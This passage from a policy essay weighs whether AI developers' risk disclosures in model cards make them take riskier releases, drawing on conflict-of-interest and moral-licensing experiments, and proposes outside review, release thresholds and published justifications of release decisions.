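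A company also has a reputation to protect, whereas the coin-jar advisers were anonymous. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020), clients rated their advisers from one to five stars and chose between two advisers in later rounds. An adviser earned 75 cents from each client who chose them, plus a 50-cent bonus if the client then picked a particular jar. Advisers gave honest estimates on average when clients did not know about the bonus, but valued a jar 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus when clients did know.

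Both defenders and critics of disclosure can use this result. Concern for their reputation kept advisers honest until disclosure gave them an excuse not to be. The effect was small, about 3 percent of a jar's value, and only marginally significant in the strictest analysis. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a company's concern for its reputation will always stop it from treating disclosure as a license to take more risk.

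The most encouraging results come from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). Advisers helped someone estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and were paid for estimates that were too high. In the first experiment, advisers could not refuse this arrangement. Those who had to disclose it overstated the number by 92 dots on average, compared with 29 for those who did not have to.

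Sah and Loewenstein then let advisers choose between that kind of payment and payment for accuracy. When nobody would find out, 63 percent accepted the conflict of interest. When they had to disclose their choice, only 33 percent did. In a third experiment with 248 university alumni, the figures were 39 and 16 percent. Most of those who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons. In the second experiment, disclosure did not significantly affect how biased the advice was among those who accepted the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed to give biased advice when they have been honest about a conflict they could not avoid, but not when they chose it themselves.

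A releaser is more like these advisers than like the ones who had no choice, because it can always decide not to publish. But an adviser who refused the conflict gave up a few dollars, whereas a company might, by withholding a model, give up the benefits of something that cost millions to train.

### How reliable moral licensing is

The wider research on moral licensing is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the original study, people who had shown that they were not racist were more likely to make a discriminatory hiring decision afterwards. Later researchers reported similar effects after people bought green products, gave to charity or imagined volunteering.

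Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of these studies with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73 percent had originally shown licensing, but only 8 percent did in the replications. In 20 percent, people who had behaved well went on to behave better, and the rest showed no clear effect. One of the researchers, Don Moore, had helped run the coin-jar experiment.

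All of those replications took place online, which may matter. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to favor positive results, they found a medium-sized licensing effect when somebody was watching and none when nobody was. Other corrections give lower estimates. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of the original study, cites one analysis that reduced the overall effect to roughly zero.

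Model cards are public, so the finding about observation gives some support to the worry that disclosure leads to riskier releases. It also suggests that people who seem to be licensing themselves are actually relying on the credit they have earned with others. If so, the moral and strategic explanations are less distinct than they seem, and a company would respond to both for much the same reason.

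### From coin jars to model weights

No study appears to have varied whether AI developers disclose risks and then measured how dangerous their releases are. Among the closest studies, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had online participants play companies competing to develop a technology. It varied how likely unsafe development was to set back a participant's own company, but not whether anyone disclosed a risk. *RiskRAG* (2025) reports that better risk information made people more cautious when choosing a model, but this finding is about people who read the documentation, not those who release the model.

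*The Perils of Agency* (2026) offers more direct evidence of how developers think. Developers of AI agents were motivated to deal with risks that threatened their product's success, but were less motivated to deal with risks that competed with product goals, raised costs or seemed to be somebody else's responsibility. A caveat that assigns a risk to users could make developers more likely to see it as somebody else's responsibility, but the study did not test this.

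The results of the advice experiments may not apply to releases. An adviser who exaggerates can think, "My client has been warned." Cedar's staff cannot honestly think that about Elsie, who has never seen the model card, so that excuse for behaving worse should be less available to them. But they will never meet Elsie, and Sah and Loewenstein note that psychological distance is likely to make advice more biased.

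Advisers disclosed that they stood to gain from bad advice, whereas a model card usually describes what the model might do and leaves out what the company stands to gain by releasing the model. In the experiments, the same person disclosed and then behaved well or badly, but at a company, a contractor might write the card while executives decide on the release. *Licensing via Credentials* mentions evidence that people can feel licensed by the good conduct of their group, but applying this to a company's documentation staff and its executives is a guess.

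In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments with more hopeful results apply poorly to real life. In several of them, disclosure worked because it was obvious when an adviser had lied. One gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, so any advice outside it was plainly dishonest. Another guaranteed that bad advisers would pay a penalty if the client asked for one. Doctors rarely face such clear cases. A doctor with ties to a drug company may sincerely believe that the company's drug is best, and nobody can easily prove otherwise.

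Cain is defending his own earlier findings here, but the argument applies to many releases. Cedar can sincerely believe that its model adds little to the risk of fraud, because it wants to publish and the evidence is uncertain. Elsie cannot prove which model the fraudster used. But outsiders can check some of a releaser's claims much more easily than they can check a doctor's motives. For example, anyone with the weights can test how quickly the safeguards fail. Disclosure is therefore more likely to improve a company's conduct when the company makes specific claims that others can test.

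This evidence gives the licensing worry some support, but not enough to predict that a company with a frank model card will release more dangerous models. In several experiments, advisers became more biased after disclosing a conflict of interest, but the effect depends on the setting and disappeared when advisers could avoid the conflict. The strategic worry is more plausible for a company, since companies routinely consider how the public will react, but it relies on the questionable assumption that a warning reduces blame.

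Candour does sometimes win trust. In *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), Sah describes an experiment in which about 450 men imagined they had prostate cancer and watched an actor playing their surgeon. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 65 percent when he did not. The admission made him seem more expert. A company that describes its model's dangers in technical detail might benefit in the same way, but an angry public could also treat the description as proof that the company knew about the dangers.

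### What release records could show

Researchers could look for signs of either worry in companies' past decisions by recording how much each developer disclosed and whether it also delayed the release, filtered its training data or kept its most dangerous models private. If disclosure replaces precaution, developers with more detailed model cards should take fewer of these steps than similar developers with less detailed ones.

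There is weak evidence so far that developers who disclose more risks also take more care over their releases. OpenAI published unusually full warnings about gpt-oss and also tested it unusually hard. Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers who reported an evaluation were more likely to document risks, although documentation was thinner for higher-performing models. Z.ai fits this pattern less well, since it delayed GLM-5.3 but did not say in the model card that its safeguards were weak.

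None of this shows that disclosure causes caution. A careful company may write a better model card and also test more, while a company with a dangerous model has more to disclose and more reason to wait. Models that companies decided not to release often leave no public record, so a study of releases would miss some of the most cautious decisions.

A rule change would provide a better test. If a hosting site began to require detailed risk disclosures, researchers could compare the same developers' releases before and after the change, and could test the weights themselves instead of relying on what the developers wrote. Similar changes in other fields have had mixed results. Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner after they had to display hygiene grades. Deck and Tracy cite research on American states that published drug companies' payments to doctors.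 Payments fell among doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose among those who had accepted more. A disclosure rule for models could likewise discourage developers with little to gain from publishing, but not the companies with the most at stake.

### The incentive to stay silent

If the public treats an admission as proof of guilt, a company has a reason to admit nothing. Suppose a scandal would bring Cedar 80 points of blame if it had frankly warned of the risk, and 60 if it had said nothing. Cedar would then do better to stay silent, and better still not to run tests that could reveal risks to disclose.

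This danger has at least as much support as the licensing worry. Bengio and colleagues write that much of what developers know about safety problems and their own test results remains undisclosed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that developers may be reluctant to report stress tests that suggest their safeguards are inadequate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, warns that without legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others understand a risk.

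People also avoid information that would make it harder to do what they want. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which participants divided money with someone else. Many used uncertainty about the other person's share as an excuse to choose selfishly while still appearing fair. A developer who suspects that a test would force it to delay a release has a similar reason not to run the test.

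Companies can benefit from staying silent because readers often do not assume, as in theory they should, that a silent company is hiding something bad. Sah and Loewenstein mention that films withheld from critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) gives the example of voluntary nutrition labels, which makers of healthier food tend to use and others often leave off. Similarly, the best models on a hosting site might have the most candid model cards, while downloaders assume that a model with an empty card is no worse than average.

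Critics can avoid rewarding silence by adding blame for concealment rather than reducing blame for disclosure. Suppose that in a scandal Cedar loses 60 points for having published the model, whether or not it gave a warning, and another 20 if it concealed what it knew. Cedar now does better by publishing an honest card than by staying silent. Waiting for the banks still saves it 6 points and loses it only 5, so it has reason to wait even if it publishes the card. This works only if somebody can find out what Cedar knew, and if Cedar can't escape the extra blame by refusing to test.

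### Arrangements that tie disclosure to precaution

Outside reviewers can make concealment harder if they see a company's test results before it publishes the weights. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling favoured sharing general findings widely and sharing sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested a safe harbour, which would protect a company from liability for what it reports. This protection should cover the report but not the release. If Cedar tells a reviewer that its safeguard failed and publishes the model anyway, it should still have to answer for publishing it.

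Reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Cain recalls that by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients, and that Enron's auditor failed to expose the company's false accounts. A reviewer that hopes to sell other services to Cedar has a reason to be lenient.

A release threshold makes publication depend on a test result. Suppose Cedar had announced, before testing, that it would not publish the weights if more than 30 of 50 listeners mistook a copied voice for the real speaker. Its actual result of 38 would have stopped the release instead of only being reported in the model card. A company could set its threshold too high or abandon it under pressure, so it should explain the level it chose and any later change. A threshold also covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to measure.

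For the many dangers that have no agreed measure, a duty to justify the release is more useful. The advisers in *Nothing to Declare* behaved better because they knew in advance that they would have to reveal a choice they could still change. A warning that fraudsters may misuse the model doesn't reveal such a choice. To reveal one, Cedar would have to write something like "We could have waited six months for banks to prepare, and we decided not to." If its executives knew from the start that they would have to publish and defend that sentence, they might decide to wait.
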